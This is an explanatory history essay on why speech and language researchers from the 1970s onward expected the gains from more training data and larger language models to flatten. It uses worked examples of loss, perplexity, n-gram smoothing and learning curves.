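# Why researchers underestimated the returns to more data and larger models

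## What was underestimated, and how returns to scale are measured

A language model assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting the next word from the words before it. Language models were first used in speech recognition, to help choose between transcripts that sound alike, and they now underlie chatbots and programming agents. Engineers can try to improve a language model by scaling it, which means training it on more text or making it larger. For decades, many researchers in speech recognition and natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language) expected the gains from scaling to fade soon.

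In *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (2000), Ronald Rosenfeld of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that language models had improved dramatically as text became available online, but that the improvement was "now beginning to asymptote", or flatten towards a limit. He expected little more improvement from the models then in use, even if online text kept growing exponentially. He also passed on an informal IBM estimate that a common type of model would stop improving at a few billion words of training text. DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model trained on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is thousands of times that amount.

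The two statements are compatible. Rosenfeld was writing mostly about n-gram models, which predict a word from the previous n−1 words by looking up how often each sequence occurred in a text collection. DeepSeek trained a large neural network. Rosenfeld looked to linguistic knowledge for a remedy, and he and many of his colleagues did not foresee how much a different type of model would improve with more text.

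The evidence of what researchers expected from more data and larger models comes mainly from speech recognition and text processing since the 1970s. It doesn't show that everyone was wrong, or that the errors were always in the same direction. Some types of model did stop improving, and some predictions about AI were too optimistic.

### Tokens, parameters and compute

"Scale" covers three quantities, the first of which is the amount of training text. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) explains that the research group Epoch AI typically counts the smallest unit that triggers a model update during training. For a system that predicts the next word, that unit is the token. Older papers count words, so comparisons across decades are approximate.

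A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training sets. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, which made it the largest model with freely downloadable parameters in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The total can mislead, because some models use only part of their parameters at a time. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters but routes each token through a small part of the network, so it uses only 49 billion for any one token.

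Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Engineers commonly estimate it as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of training tokens. The factor is six because making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four more. For the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, the formula gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or roughly 10²⁵ operations. The estimate leaves out some of the work, but it shows that training the same model on ten times as much text takes ten times the compute, and that training a model ten times larger on that text takes a hundred times the compute.

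### Loss, perplexity and word error rate

Researchers usually measure whether scaling helped by computing a model's cross-entropy loss on held-out text, which is text kept out of the training data. At each position in the text, they take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, then average over all positions. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero.

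Take the sentence "She drank cold water", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model assigns these invented probabilities:

| Word | Probability given the words before it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| drank | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| cold | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| water | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The last column adds up to 10.82, and dividing by four gives a loss of 2.70. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 15, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A perplexity of 15 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as it would be with 15 equally likely words at each position.

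Older papers often use logarithms to base 2. Chen and Goodman (1999), in *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*, define the loss that way and raise 2 to the power of the loss to get the perplexity, which is the same whichever base is used. In base 2 the example has a loss of 3.9. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, so a compression program built on this model would need an average of 3.9 bits to store each word.

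Small differences in loss matter because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. If a second model gave "cold" a probability of 0.20 and the other three words the same probabilities as before, the loss would fall by only 0.17, to 2.53, but the perplexity would fall by 16 per cent, to 12.6. Rosenfeld's rule of thumb was that a 5 per cent cut in perplexity usually has no practical significance, 10 to 20 per cent is noteworthy, and 30 per cent or more over a good baseline is quite significant, and rare. These cuts correspond to drops in loss of about 0.05, 0.11 to 0.22, and 0.36 or more.

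Speech recognition has its own measure, the word error rate, which is closer to what users care about. It is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "please call the bank today" and the machine writes "please call a bank", one word is wrong and one is missing out of five, so the rate is 40 per cent. Insertions can push it above 100 per cent.

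A classic speech recogniser multiplies the probability of the sound given a sentence by the probability of the sentence itself, and searches for the sentence with the highest product. The language model supplies only the second probability, so improving it helps where the sound is ambiguous. This is one reason why loss and error rate do not change in proportion. Rosenfeld cites a model that cut perplexity by up to 39 per cent against a trigram baseline (an n-gram model that uses the two previous words) and the word error rate by up to 14 per cent. He adds that the literature contains many counterexamples even to the weaker rule that lower perplexity means fewer errors. Chen and Goodman found the link between perplexity and errors especially strong among n-gram models that differ only in how they adjust their counts for rare and unseen sequences.

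Loss figures also depend heavily on the test text. Rosenfeld reports that a model trained on Dow Jones newswire stories had double the perplexity on Associated Press stories from the same period, which is an increase of 0.69 in loss. Companies today also split text into tokens in different ways, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, names as one of two obvious problems with comparing their models by perplexity. A loss of 2.5 therefore means little unless the text and units are known. Comparisons over time work best when one team tests all its models on one fixed collection, as OpenAI did for the 13 models that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) discuss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

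### Three shapes of learning curve

A learning curve plots loss, or error, against the amount of training data. Suppose that a laboratory trains the same type of model on one, two, five and ten million words and wants to know what ten billion would bring. Three formulas could describe its results, with x standing for millions of words:

- a straight line against the logarithm of the data, L = 4 − 0.5 log₁₀ x, in which every tenfold increase takes the same amount off the loss;
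- a power law, L = 4x^(−0.058), in which every tenfold increase removes the same proportion of the loss, here one eighth;
- a power law with a floor, L = 3 + x^(−0.301), in which every tenfold increase halves whatever part of the loss lies above 3.

The floor is the irreducible loss, which no amount of scaling removes. The numbers are invented so that the curves meet at one million and at ten million words.

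| Training words | Straight line | Power law | Power law with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 million | 3.85 | 3.84 | 3.81 |
| 5 million | 3.65 | 3.64 | 3.62 |
| 10 million | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 100 million | 3.00 | 3.06 | 3.25 |
| 1 billion | 2.50 | 2.68 | 3.13 |
| 10 billion | 2.00 | 2.34 | 3.06 |

Within the range that the laboratory measured, the curves are never more than about 0.04 apart. This is a difference in perplexity of about 4 per cent, which Rosenfeld would have expected to be too small to matter in practice. With a thousand times more text than the largest amount measured, the curves predict perplexities of about 7, 10 and 21. A researcher who assumes the floor would advise against collecting more than about a hundred million words, while one who assumes the straight line would keep collecting. The measurements, which stop at ten million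 words, offer little support for either assumption.

The straight line cannot hold forever, because it would reach a loss of zero at 100 trillion words and then turn negative, which is impossible. The plain power law never reaches zero but keeps approaching it, as if text were perfectly predictable given enough data. People can continue most sentences in more than one way, so the loss must have a floor above zero, and every learning curve for text eventually flattens. Researchers can disagree about where it flattens, and the height of the floor is hard to estimate until the curve is fairly close to it.

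The floor also depends on the type of model. A model that predicts each word from only the previous one can't use information from earlier in the sentence, however much text it is trained on. Saturation, the point after which more data brings almost no improvement, therefore depends on both the type of model and the type of text. Finding that one type of model has saturated does not show how another would perform with the same collection of text.

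The choice of axis can also mislead. On an ordinary scale, where each million words takes up the same width, all three curves seem to level off, so returns appear to diminish whichever formula holds. Even with the straight-line formula, the first 0.5 of improvement takes nine million more words and the next 0.5 takes ninety million. On a logarithmic scale, only the curve with the floor bends strongly.

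Real loss curves are rarely as clean as invented ones. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a small AI company, gives the loss of four training runs on held-out code, measured in bits per byte to cancel out differences in how models split text. The runs, labeled from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations of compute, reached losses of 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194. Loss therefore fell by 0.024, then 0.020, then 0.008. The last drop may be the smallest because loss is approaching a floor, but it might also reflect a less well-tuned large run or uneven spacing between runs, since the labels give only a power of ten. Four points are too few to tell. Magic nevertheless fits a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from data, parameters or compute, and extends it beyond its largest run. Forecasts about scale usually extend a trend in this way, whether or not the forecaster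 writes down a formula.

### Four beliefs about the end of scaling

The claim that scaling will stop working can mean four different things, and each requires a different kind of evidence. Later sections cover which of the four claims proved wrong and which researchers made them.

Rosenfeld claimed that, for a given type of model, the curve relating data to quality would flatten. Testing this means training that type of model on much more text. He assumed the web would keep growing and had no doubts about the supply of text.

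Other people trust the curve but doubt that anyone will ever have the data or the compute to move along it. The relevant evidence is how much of each is available and how fast its use is growing. Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 per year and that the largest contain tens of trillions of words. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is about ten times larger than the largest of these before filtering. At that growth rate, a tenfold reserve would last less than two years. A data shortage would halt progress, and new sources of data could end the shortage, but neither would change the curve.

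One could also accept both the curve and the supply but deny that lower loss brings useful abilities. A model might get better at guessing commas and stock phrases, but no better at reasoning. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues the opposite in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing that most modern methods harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of text. His published figures, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), show how little the loss itself reveals about a model's abilities. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test set, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. The drop is a 14 per cent cut in perplexity, which would have counted as noteworthy under Rosenfeld's rule.

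Nobody could have predicted the mathematical ability from that number. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also notes that log-perplexity measures prediction rather than success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate. Part of the difficulty is that developers now train models in stages. Pretraining, the first and most general stage, teaches next-token prediction on a very large text collection. Jared Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. It doesn't account for later reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as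 solving science problems and writing code. A new ability may therefore be only partly due to the fall in loss.

Finally, one can accept that more scale would work and still think it a bad bargain. Along the straight line in the table above, each further 0.5 reduction in loss requires ten times as much text as the last, so the value of the improvement has to rise steeply to justify the expense. Magic says that it matched DeepSeek's larger model for about half a million dollars, then scaled up tenfold for about four million. The scale-up reduced the loss on the held-out code from 0.202 to 0.194 bits per byte. Whether that 0.008 is worth several million dollars depends on what customers will pay for the resulting model, which a learning curve doesn't measure. It also depends on training methods, since Magic estimates that reaching the same quality with DeepSeek's recipe would have cost more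 than 100 million dollars.

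## 1972 to 2001: how word-counting models succeeded and then seemed to run out of gains

The forecast that n-gram models would soon stop improving came from people who had long argued that computers should learn language from data. Rosenfeld, for example, had worked as a summer intern in the IBM group that made these models the standard in speech recognition, against the prevailing opinion in linguistics and among influential engineers.

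### The case against statistics

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky published an argument against statistical models of grammar. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense but grammatical, while the same words in reverse order are ungrammatical. Presumably neither sequence had ever occurred in English before, so any statistical model would have to rule out both on the same grounds. According to *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the IBM group's leader, this argument effectively undermined n-gram models as accounts of grammar. Chomsky later called the notion of the probability of a sentence "entirely useless".

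The argument assumes that a model must treat all unseen sequences alike. A model that only divides one count by another does, because it gives them all a probability of zero. But a model can also sort words into classes. If adjectives often come before nouns and adverbs before verbs in its training text, such a model can give Chomsky's first sentence a higher probability than the second, even if neither appeared there. Liberman notes that later work showed the general claim to be false, and Wilks (1994), writing about the dispute over IBM's translation system, accepted that Chomsky's example did not count against IBM's approach.

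In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig also summarises a wider objection of Chomsky's, that engineering success is irrelevant to science and that people don't choose the third word of a sentence by looking up the previous two in a table of probabilities. This objection is about explanation and would stand even if a model predicted text perfectly, so it implies nothing about how much a model gains from more data.

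John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, objected on engineering grounds. In 1966 he had chaired a committee whose report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later, in a published letter titled "Whither speech recognition?", he wrote that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He said they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything certain from the work.

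Pierce also made the scientific point that people don't recognise speech by sound alone. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a retrospective that borrows the title of Pierce's letter, recounts Pierce's example of a conversation on a noisy train. Native English speakers can follow it when a fluent foreigner can't, because native speakers are always guessing what the speaker means. Pierce concluded that a machine would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language to transcribe whatever anyone said.

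Bell Laboratories stopped its research on speech recognition, and a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it several years later. Most other American companies and universities either left the field or, Liberman writes, worked only on very limited problems, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary spoken by a known speaker.

### How IBM's speech group won with data

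In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), Frederick Jelinek recalls that IBM feared its customers would eventually need no more computing power, and that somebody suggested speech recognition because it would use a great deal. IBM set up a group in 1972, and Jelinek, an information theorist on leave from Cornell University, took it over that summer.

The group began with an artificial language. A small grammar generated sentences such as "Some matters survive never between those systems", and volunteers read them aloud. Because the researchers had written the grammar, they knew the exact probability of every sentence, and the perplexity was only about 7. Around 1978 they moved on to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and had to estimate the probabilities. They thought the right method should involve English grammar. Stan Petrick, a linguist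 in the group, told them not to worry because he would "just make a little grammar". He never did, and the group used trigrams instead, at the suggestion of the computer designer John Cocke.

A trigram model is a crude substitute for Pierce's native speaker on the train. It records only which words tend to follow one another in written English, not what a speaker means, but that was enough to make recognition of natural speech workable.

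The group also answered Pierce's complaint that the field ran no real experiments by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test material, scored by computer. Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme at the US defence research agency DARPA in 1986, adopted the practice for all the teams he funded. Liberman credits it with letting many small improvements accumulate over decades, contrary to what many well-informed people had expected. But the practice probably also produced little evidence about what more text would do, because teams that all trained on the same text could win only with a better method.

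"There's no data like more data" became the IBM group's best-known saying. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history, attributes it to the physicist Robert Mercer, one of the group's leading members, at a meeting at Arden House in 1985. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Signal Symbol Measure Model* treats it as the group's mandate from 1972 onwards. (The speech researcher Moore, in *There's No Data Like More Data*, later added the question "but when will enough be enough?") The group followed this principle when it commissioned Lancaster University to annotate a large collection of sentences with their grammatical structure, asking it to put quantity ahead of quality if necessary. Local people without linguistic training did the work, and the researchers trusted that the annotators' mistakes would cancel out.

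In 1987 the group turned to translation, though none of its researchers spoke French at the time. The Canadian parliament publishes its proceedings in English and French, so every sentence comes with a human translation. From these pairs, a computer can estimate how likely a French sentence is as a translation of an English one. To translate a French sentence, the program looks for the English sentence with the highest product of two probabilities, one from the translation pairs and one from an English language model. The group had used the same formula for speech.

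Jelinek's group sent its first results to Coling, a conference on computational linguistics, and in March 1988 an anonymous reviewer turned them down. The reviewer wrote that statistical translation had been "universally recognized as mistaken by 1950" and that "the crude force of computers is not science." The group published the method in 1990, with Peter Brown as first author. In 2009 Jelinek described the statistical approach as clearly dominant in both speech recognition and translation.

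### Turning counts into probabilities

The way an n-gram model gets its probabilities helps explain why members of this camp came to expect a plateau. The simplest trigram model estimates how likely "Tuesday" is after "party on" by dividing the number of times "party on Tuesday" occurs in the training text by the number of times "party on" occurs.

Goodman (2001), in the Microsoft Research technical report *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, shows how this goes wrong. Suppose that "party on" occurs 20 times, never before "Tuesday" and once before "Stan", in a remark about a colleague's birthday. Dividing the counts gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0 and "Stan" a probability of 1/20. A speech recogniser using these estimates could never write "Tuesday" after "party on", however clearly the speaker pronounced it. The estimate for "Stan" is far too high because it rests on one chance event.

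Engineers therefore smooth the counts, which means that they take some probability from sequences that occurred and give it to sequences that did not. Jelinek's group first did this with a weighted average:

P(w | u, v) = λ₃ f(w | u, v) + λ₂ f(w | v) + λ₁ f(w)

Here u and v are the two previous words, w is the word to predict, and f is a relative frequency in the training text. The weights λ add to 1. If "Tuesday" makes up 1 per cent of the words that follow "on" and 0.05 per cent of all words, then weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give it a probability after "party on" of 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.0005, or about 0.003. This probability is no longer zero, but "Stan" still gets at least 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, about ten times as much.

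In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a formula that corrects the tendency of raw counts to overrate sequences seen only once. Let n₁ be the number of different sequences that occur exactly once, n₂ the number that occur exactly twice, and so on. Good showed that a count of r should shrink to (r + 1) × nᵣ₊₁ / nᵣ. If a text of five million words contains one million trigrams that occur once and 200,000 that occur twice, a count of 1 shrinks to 2 × 200,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.4. The formula also gives the total probability to set aside for unseen sequences, which is n₁ divided by the length of the text, or one fifth in this example. Slava Katz of IBM built a popular method on this formula in 1987. His model uses the reduced trigram count if the trigram occurred in the text, and otherwise falls back on the bigram.

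A model that falls back on overall word frequency can overestimate how likely some words are. "Francisco" is common in American newspapers, so such a model gives it a fairly high probability after "on", even though it hardly ever follows any word but "San". Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney proposed counting how many different words each word follows, a number that is large for "Tuesday" and tiny for "Francisco". In the comparisons Goodman had made with Stanley Chen, versions of this method beat all the others.

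Smoothing improves a model's guesses about sequences missing from its training text, but it doesn't supply the missing counts. Goodman's vocabulary had 58,546 words, which allows about 200 trillion different trigrams, or some 700,000 for every word in his largest training text. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too numerous to collect. Rosenfeld reports that after 38 million words of newspaper articles, a third of the trigrams in new articles from the same source had never appeared before, and the vast majority of the rest had appeared only once. More text fills some of these gaps but also introduces new rare combinations. Adding one more word of context multiplies the number of possible sequences by the size of the vocabulary.

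### Signs of saturation

In 2000, Rosenfeld passed on an informal IBM estimate that bigram models, which use one previous word, would effectively saturate within several hundred million words of training data, and trigram models, which use two, within a few billion. He added that researchers already had that much data in several domains.

He published no learning curve to support the estimate, and his earlier measurements don't show a plateau. For *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling* (Rosenfeld, 1996), he trained trigram models on three amounts of *Wall Street Journal* text and tested them all on the same 325,000 words. The loss in the table is calculated from his perplexities.

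| Training words | Perplexity | Loss (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 269 | 5.59 |
| 5 million | 173 | 5.15 |
| 38 million | 105 | 4.65 |

The second step cut perplexity by 39 per cent, a large and rare improvement by Rosenfeld's rule of thumb. The loss fell by 0.63 per tenfold increase in text on the first step and 0.57 on the second, so the curve bends slightly, if at all. These figures don't refute IBM's estimate of how much text it would take to saturate trigrams, because 38 million words is only about a hundredth of that amount. But anyone who believed the estimate was relying on a part of the curve that Rosenfeld had not measured.

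Rosenfeld had firmer evidence that much of the available text was of little use. Researchers were working on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations that was notoriously hard to transcribe. They had only 2.5 million words of transcribed conversation to train their language model on. Adding 40 million words of newspaper text, or even 140 million words of broadcast news, improved performance by only a few percentage points. Rosenfeld writes that, by some estimates, another million words of telephone conversation would have helped more than 30 million words from other sources.

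The huge addition of text produced only a small gain because it was the wrong kind of text, though people could easily take the result for saturation. Newspapers rarely print anything like "yeah, no, I mean", so the model's counts for such phrases stayed low. Rosenfeld himself blamed the methods for combining text from different sources, which he thought were too crude.

His remedy for the plateau was linguistic knowledge. He complained that n-gram models "may as well" have been modelling a sequence of arbitrary symbols, and that their success had stifled work on anything better. He quoted Jelinek's call, at the close of a 1995 workshop, to "put language back into language modeling". Jelinek recalls that the IBM group had always been dissatisfied with n-grams and "sure" that a grammatical approach would do better. So far it mostly had not. Information about parts of speech failed to strengthen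 IBM's language models. One early attempt to predict words using more flexible questions about the previous 20 words took many months of training and cut perplexity by 4 per cent. IBM's later versions did bring improvements, but the group judged them not worth the added complexity. Jelinek remarked that they were even less worthwhile once the internet had made enormous amounts of text available.

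### Goodman's combined model

Joshua Goodman tested how much combining every good technique would improve a language model. He trained on four amounts of business news, from 100,000 to 284 million words, and compared his models with a trigram model that used Katz's smoothing. The combined model cut perplexity by 50 per cent when trained on the least text and by 41 per cent when trained on the most. He believed these were the largest reductions reported against a fair baseline.

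The fall from 50 to 41 per cent looks like diminishing returns to data, but it measures something else. At each size, Goodman compared two models that had learned from the same text. The ordinary trigram model also improved as the text grew, and this left less for his techniques to add. His results for the separate techniques, each measured in bits per word against a simpler model, make this clearer:

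| Technique | Gain with 100,000 words | Gain with 284 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Caching (raising the probability of words already used in the document) | up to 0.6 | up to 0.23 |
| Grouping similar words into classes | about 0.2 | about 0.1 |
| Separate models for different types of sentence | about 0.1 | nearly 0.3 |

Word classes help when counts are missing. If the training text contains "party on Wednesday" but not "party on Tuesday", a model can use the class of weekdays to estimate how likely the second phrase is. With enough text, both phrases appear and the class adds less. This part of the decline is therefore evidence that more text reduced the need for clever methods. By contrast, separate models for different types of sentence became more useful with more text, because each of them needs many examples. Goodman thought this was one of his most interesting findings and expected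 the technique to benefit as computers and text collections grew.

Goodman found a similar interaction when he varied n. With 100,000 words, performance levelled off at trigrams. With the full text, six-grams were still 0.02 bits better than five-grams, and seven-grams 0.01 bits better than six-grams, which he considered interesting but of no practical importance. Earlier researchers had reported that contexts longer than two words brought little benefit, and Goodman traced this partly to a fault in their smoothing method. Katz smoothing works badly for sequences seen only once, and longer sequences are more often seen only once. Models that used it got worse beyond about trigrams, while those that used Kneser-Ney smoothing kept improving or at least held steady.

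Goodman was still pessimistic. He titled one part of his report "All hope abandon, ye who enter here" and called it a "long rambling cynical diatribe" in the margin. It argued that meaningful, practical reductions in word error rate were hopeless. His combined model cut perplexity by 38 per cent on text without punctuation but word error rate by only 8.9 per cent, and he estimated that a full version would be about 32 times the size of a standard trigram model. No product could use it. He also warned that perplexity figures could make progress look larger than it was. A cut from 100 to 90 is a 10 per cent reduction in perplexity, but only about a 2 per cent reduction in bits per word, from 6.64 to 6.49.

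Goodman's pessimism was therefore mainly about the computing resources that improvements required. Unlike Rosenfeld, he did not predict that more text would stop helping. Another team had built a model that was four times larger than its baseline and took 32 times the computing time. Goodman wrote that one could probably get comparable improvements "simply by using more language model training data".

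### Why a trigram model must saturate

The belief in a plateau also had a mathematical basis, and here the pessimists were on solid ground. Write p(w | u, v) for the true probability of the word w after the words u and v in some kind of text, and q(w | u, v) for the model's estimate. The model's expected loss on new text of that kind is

L = −Σ p(u, v, w) ln q(w | u, v)

where the sum runs over all triples of words. Adding and subtracting the logarithm of the true probability splits this into two parts:

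L = −Σ p(u, v, w) ln p(w | u, v) + Σ p(u, v, w) ln [p(w | u, v) / q(w | u, v)]

The part before the plus sign is the entropy of a word given the two before it. It depends only on the true probabilities of the language, so training can't change it. The part after the plus sign is the penalty for wrong estimates. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the estimates equal the true probabilities for every pair of previous words that occurs.

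If the training text is of the same kind as the test text, relative frequencies approach the true probabilities as the training text grows. The penalty for inaccurate estimates then shrinks towards zero, and the loss falls towards its minimum, the entropy of a word given the two before it. If the training text is of a different kind, the estimates settle on the wrong probabilities, and some of the penalty remains however much text there is. This happened when researchers trained models on newspapers to transcribe telephone calls.

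A small example shows the floor. Imagine a language in which half the sentences begin "the key to the cabinet is" and half begin "the keys to the cabinet are". When a trigram model has to choose between "is" and "are", it uses only the words "the cabinet", which are the same in both cases. Suppose it trains on samples in which the share of "is" happens to be close to a half, but not exact:

| Sentences in the training text | Sentences with "is" | Estimated probability of "is" | Loss at this word |
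|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.7136 |
| 1,000 | 520 | 0.52 | 0.6939 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,500 | 0.5005 | 0.6931 |

The floor in this table is ln 2, or 0.6931, the loss from guessing by coin toss. Going from ten sentences to a thousand lowers the loss by 0.02, and the next 999,000 sentences lower it by less than 0.001. A five-gram model, which also uses "key to" or "keys to", gets its loss at this word close to zero after a few examples, though someone who saw only this table might conclude that the word is unpredictable.

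The five-gram model is also limited. If "old oak" comes before "cabinet", the noun that decides the verb falls outside the model's four-word window, and its choice of verb is again no better than chance. Lengthening the window would make the counts sparser, because an n-gram model learns about each sequence of words separately. Rosenfeld gives the example of "gold prices fell to" and "gold prices fell yesterday to", which a trigram model treats as unrelated histories although almost the same words can follow both. Someone who knows that a verb agrees with its subject can apply that rule to a new description of the cabinet without seeing more examples.

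### Where the inference failed

Saturation is therefore certain for a fixed n, and Rosenfeld was right to expect it, since his forecast covered only the models then in use. But the mathematics doesn't establish how much text it takes to get close to the floor, and he had only the informal estimate for that.

Engineers with more text could also use a longer n-gram, which had a lower floor. In Goodman's experiments, the useful length of context grew with the amount of text. Google later used five-gram models containing 12 billion n-grams, according to *Large Scale Language Modeling in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chelba, 2012).

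The weak step in Rosenfeld's argument came after the forecast, when he wrote that "one can only go so far without knowledge" and proposed that people should provide it. Experts might correct the computer's word classes by hand, for example by putting "Tuesday" with the other weekdays when it was too rare in the text for the program to place it. Or they might encode their beliefs about language as a starting point, which the data could then override. The limit on how much trigram models can improve does show that a better model must use more context, but a different type of model might learn to do that from the same text, without a linguist's help.

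The pessimists knew that there was a lot left to learn. A model's loss on English is an upper bound on the true entropy of English, and in 1992 Brown and his IBM colleagues used a trigram model to establish a bound of 1.75 bits per character. The bound alone doesn't show how far below it the true value lies, but people's guesses give some idea. IBM had people predict the next word of a document and compared them with a trigram model. In 40 per cent of the cases where the person did better, the word or a related one had already occurred in the document, according to a private communication that Rosenfeld cites. Rosenfeld later wrote that people beat the models "easily, routinely and substantially" in all such experiments. He attributed this to reasoning about language, common sense and the subject matter, and it was a main reason he wanted to build such knowledge into the models.

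The expectation that purely data-driven methods would succeed for a while and then give way to theory persisted after the era of trigram models. Kenneth Church, who had helped win computational linguistics over to statistics in the 1980s, included a timeline in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) that showed the field swinging between empiricism and rationalism every couple of decades. He labeled the 2010s "A Return to Rationalism?"

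Goodman's report already described a candidate for the different type of model. In 2000 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal had trained a small neural network that represented each word by 30 numbers and predicted the next word from the numbers for the preceding words. The network learned these numbers during training, so words that behaved alike could end up with similar numbers, and what it learned about one word could carry over to the others. Goodman obtained the team's data and tried to beat the result. An ordinary trigram with Kneser-Ney smoothing had a perplexity of 316, and the best neural network, averaged with a trigram model, had reached 258. Goodman's most elaborate n-gram combination reached 254.6 using no more context than the network. He called this lead of under 2 per cent "meaningless" because the Montreal team had used a poor trigram model and could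 easily have done better. He concluded that the neural results "really are very good" and that the approach seemed very promising, though he marked the passage as "boring details" in the margin.

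## 2001 to 2022: how much recorded speech a machine was thought to need

A classic speech recogniser needs an acoustic model as well as a language model. The acoustic model judges how well the sound fits a sentence. It learns from transcribed recordings, which around 2000 were much harder to get than text. In *Investigating lightly supervised acoustic model training*, Lamel, Gauvain and Adda (2001) called transcribing by hand time-consuming and expensive, since it takes trained people and a lot of supervision.

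Researchers nevertheless asked for more recordings. In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2003), Roger Moore estimated how many hours of speech a machine would need to match a human listener. His highest figure was ten million hours, or about 70 lifetimes of listening. He published the data behind his estimate, so anyone can redo the calculation.

### How far machines lagged behind listeners

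Moore relied on a survey from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the size of the gap. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) gathered the lowest published error rates of machines and people on the same or similar speech.

| Speech | Best machine, % wrong | People, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (whole strings) | 0.72 | 0.009 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 5 | 1.6 |
| Queries to a naval database | 3.6 | 0.1 |
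| Business news read aloud, good microphone | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| Business news read aloud, cheap microphone | 24 | 0.8 |
| Telephone conversations | 43 | 4 |

The machines made three to eighty times as many errors as the human listeners, and often more than ten times as many. Both columns overstate performance. Lippmann used the best recogniser for each type of speech, and no single system could have achieved all these results. Some of the human figures, including those for business news, come from a majority vote among three listeners, which sometimes halved the number of errors.

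Lippmann also had evidence that the gap arose because people were better at hearing the sounds. When listeners heard nonsense such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", where the meaning is no help, they got only 2 per cent of the inserted words wrong. A recogniser working without a grammar, on a vocabulary of similar size, got 17 per cent wrong. These results counted against John Pierce's 1969 argument that people follow speech by guessing what the speaker means. Lippmann therefore called for better acoustic modelling, along with better language models and better handling of noise and casual speech. He did not call for more data, though he named it as one reason the error rate on telephone conversations had already fallen from 67 to about 40 per cent.

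### A straight line to ten million hours

To estimate how much data would close the gap, Moore needed to know how quickly errors fell as training data grew. He found very little published research on this. The exception was the work of Lamel's group in France, which studied radio and television news and wanted to avoid the cost of transcripts. The group used an existing recogniser to transcribe the broadcasts, then trained a new acoustic model on those transcripts, mistakes included. In a variant, the group used captions or other existing transcripts to filter out unreliable passages.

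| Unfiltered speech, hours | 8 | 17 | 28 | 76 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, % | 26.4 | 25.2 | 24.3 | 22.4 | 21.0 |
| **Filtered speech, hours** | **6** | **13** | **21** | **57** | **108** |
| Word error rate, % | 25.7 | 23.7 | 22.5 | 21.1 | 19.9 |

Moore plotted these error rates against the logarithm of the hours and got two nearly straight, parallel lines. From 8 to 140 hours of unfiltered speech, the error rate fell by 5.4 points. The data grew 17.5 times, or 1.24 tenfold steps, so each tenfold increase removed about 4.3 points. At that rate, removing the remaining 21.0 points would take another 4.8 tenfold steps, or roughly ten million hours (140 × 10^4.8). The same calculation for the filtered data gives about three million hours. Moore got 600,000 to 800,000 hours from a later paper by the same group, whose data included speech transcribed by hand.

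He then estimated how much speech people hear. A Dutch study had found that adults speak directly to a young baby for about 20 minutes a day. American recordings of 42 families suggested about 800 hours a year for a child of two or three. For adults, he assumed two hours of conversation and 3.7 hours of radio or television a day. By these rough figures, a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an 80-year-old about 150,000. His two ranges together run from 600,000 to ten million hours, or between 4 and 70 lifetimes of listening.

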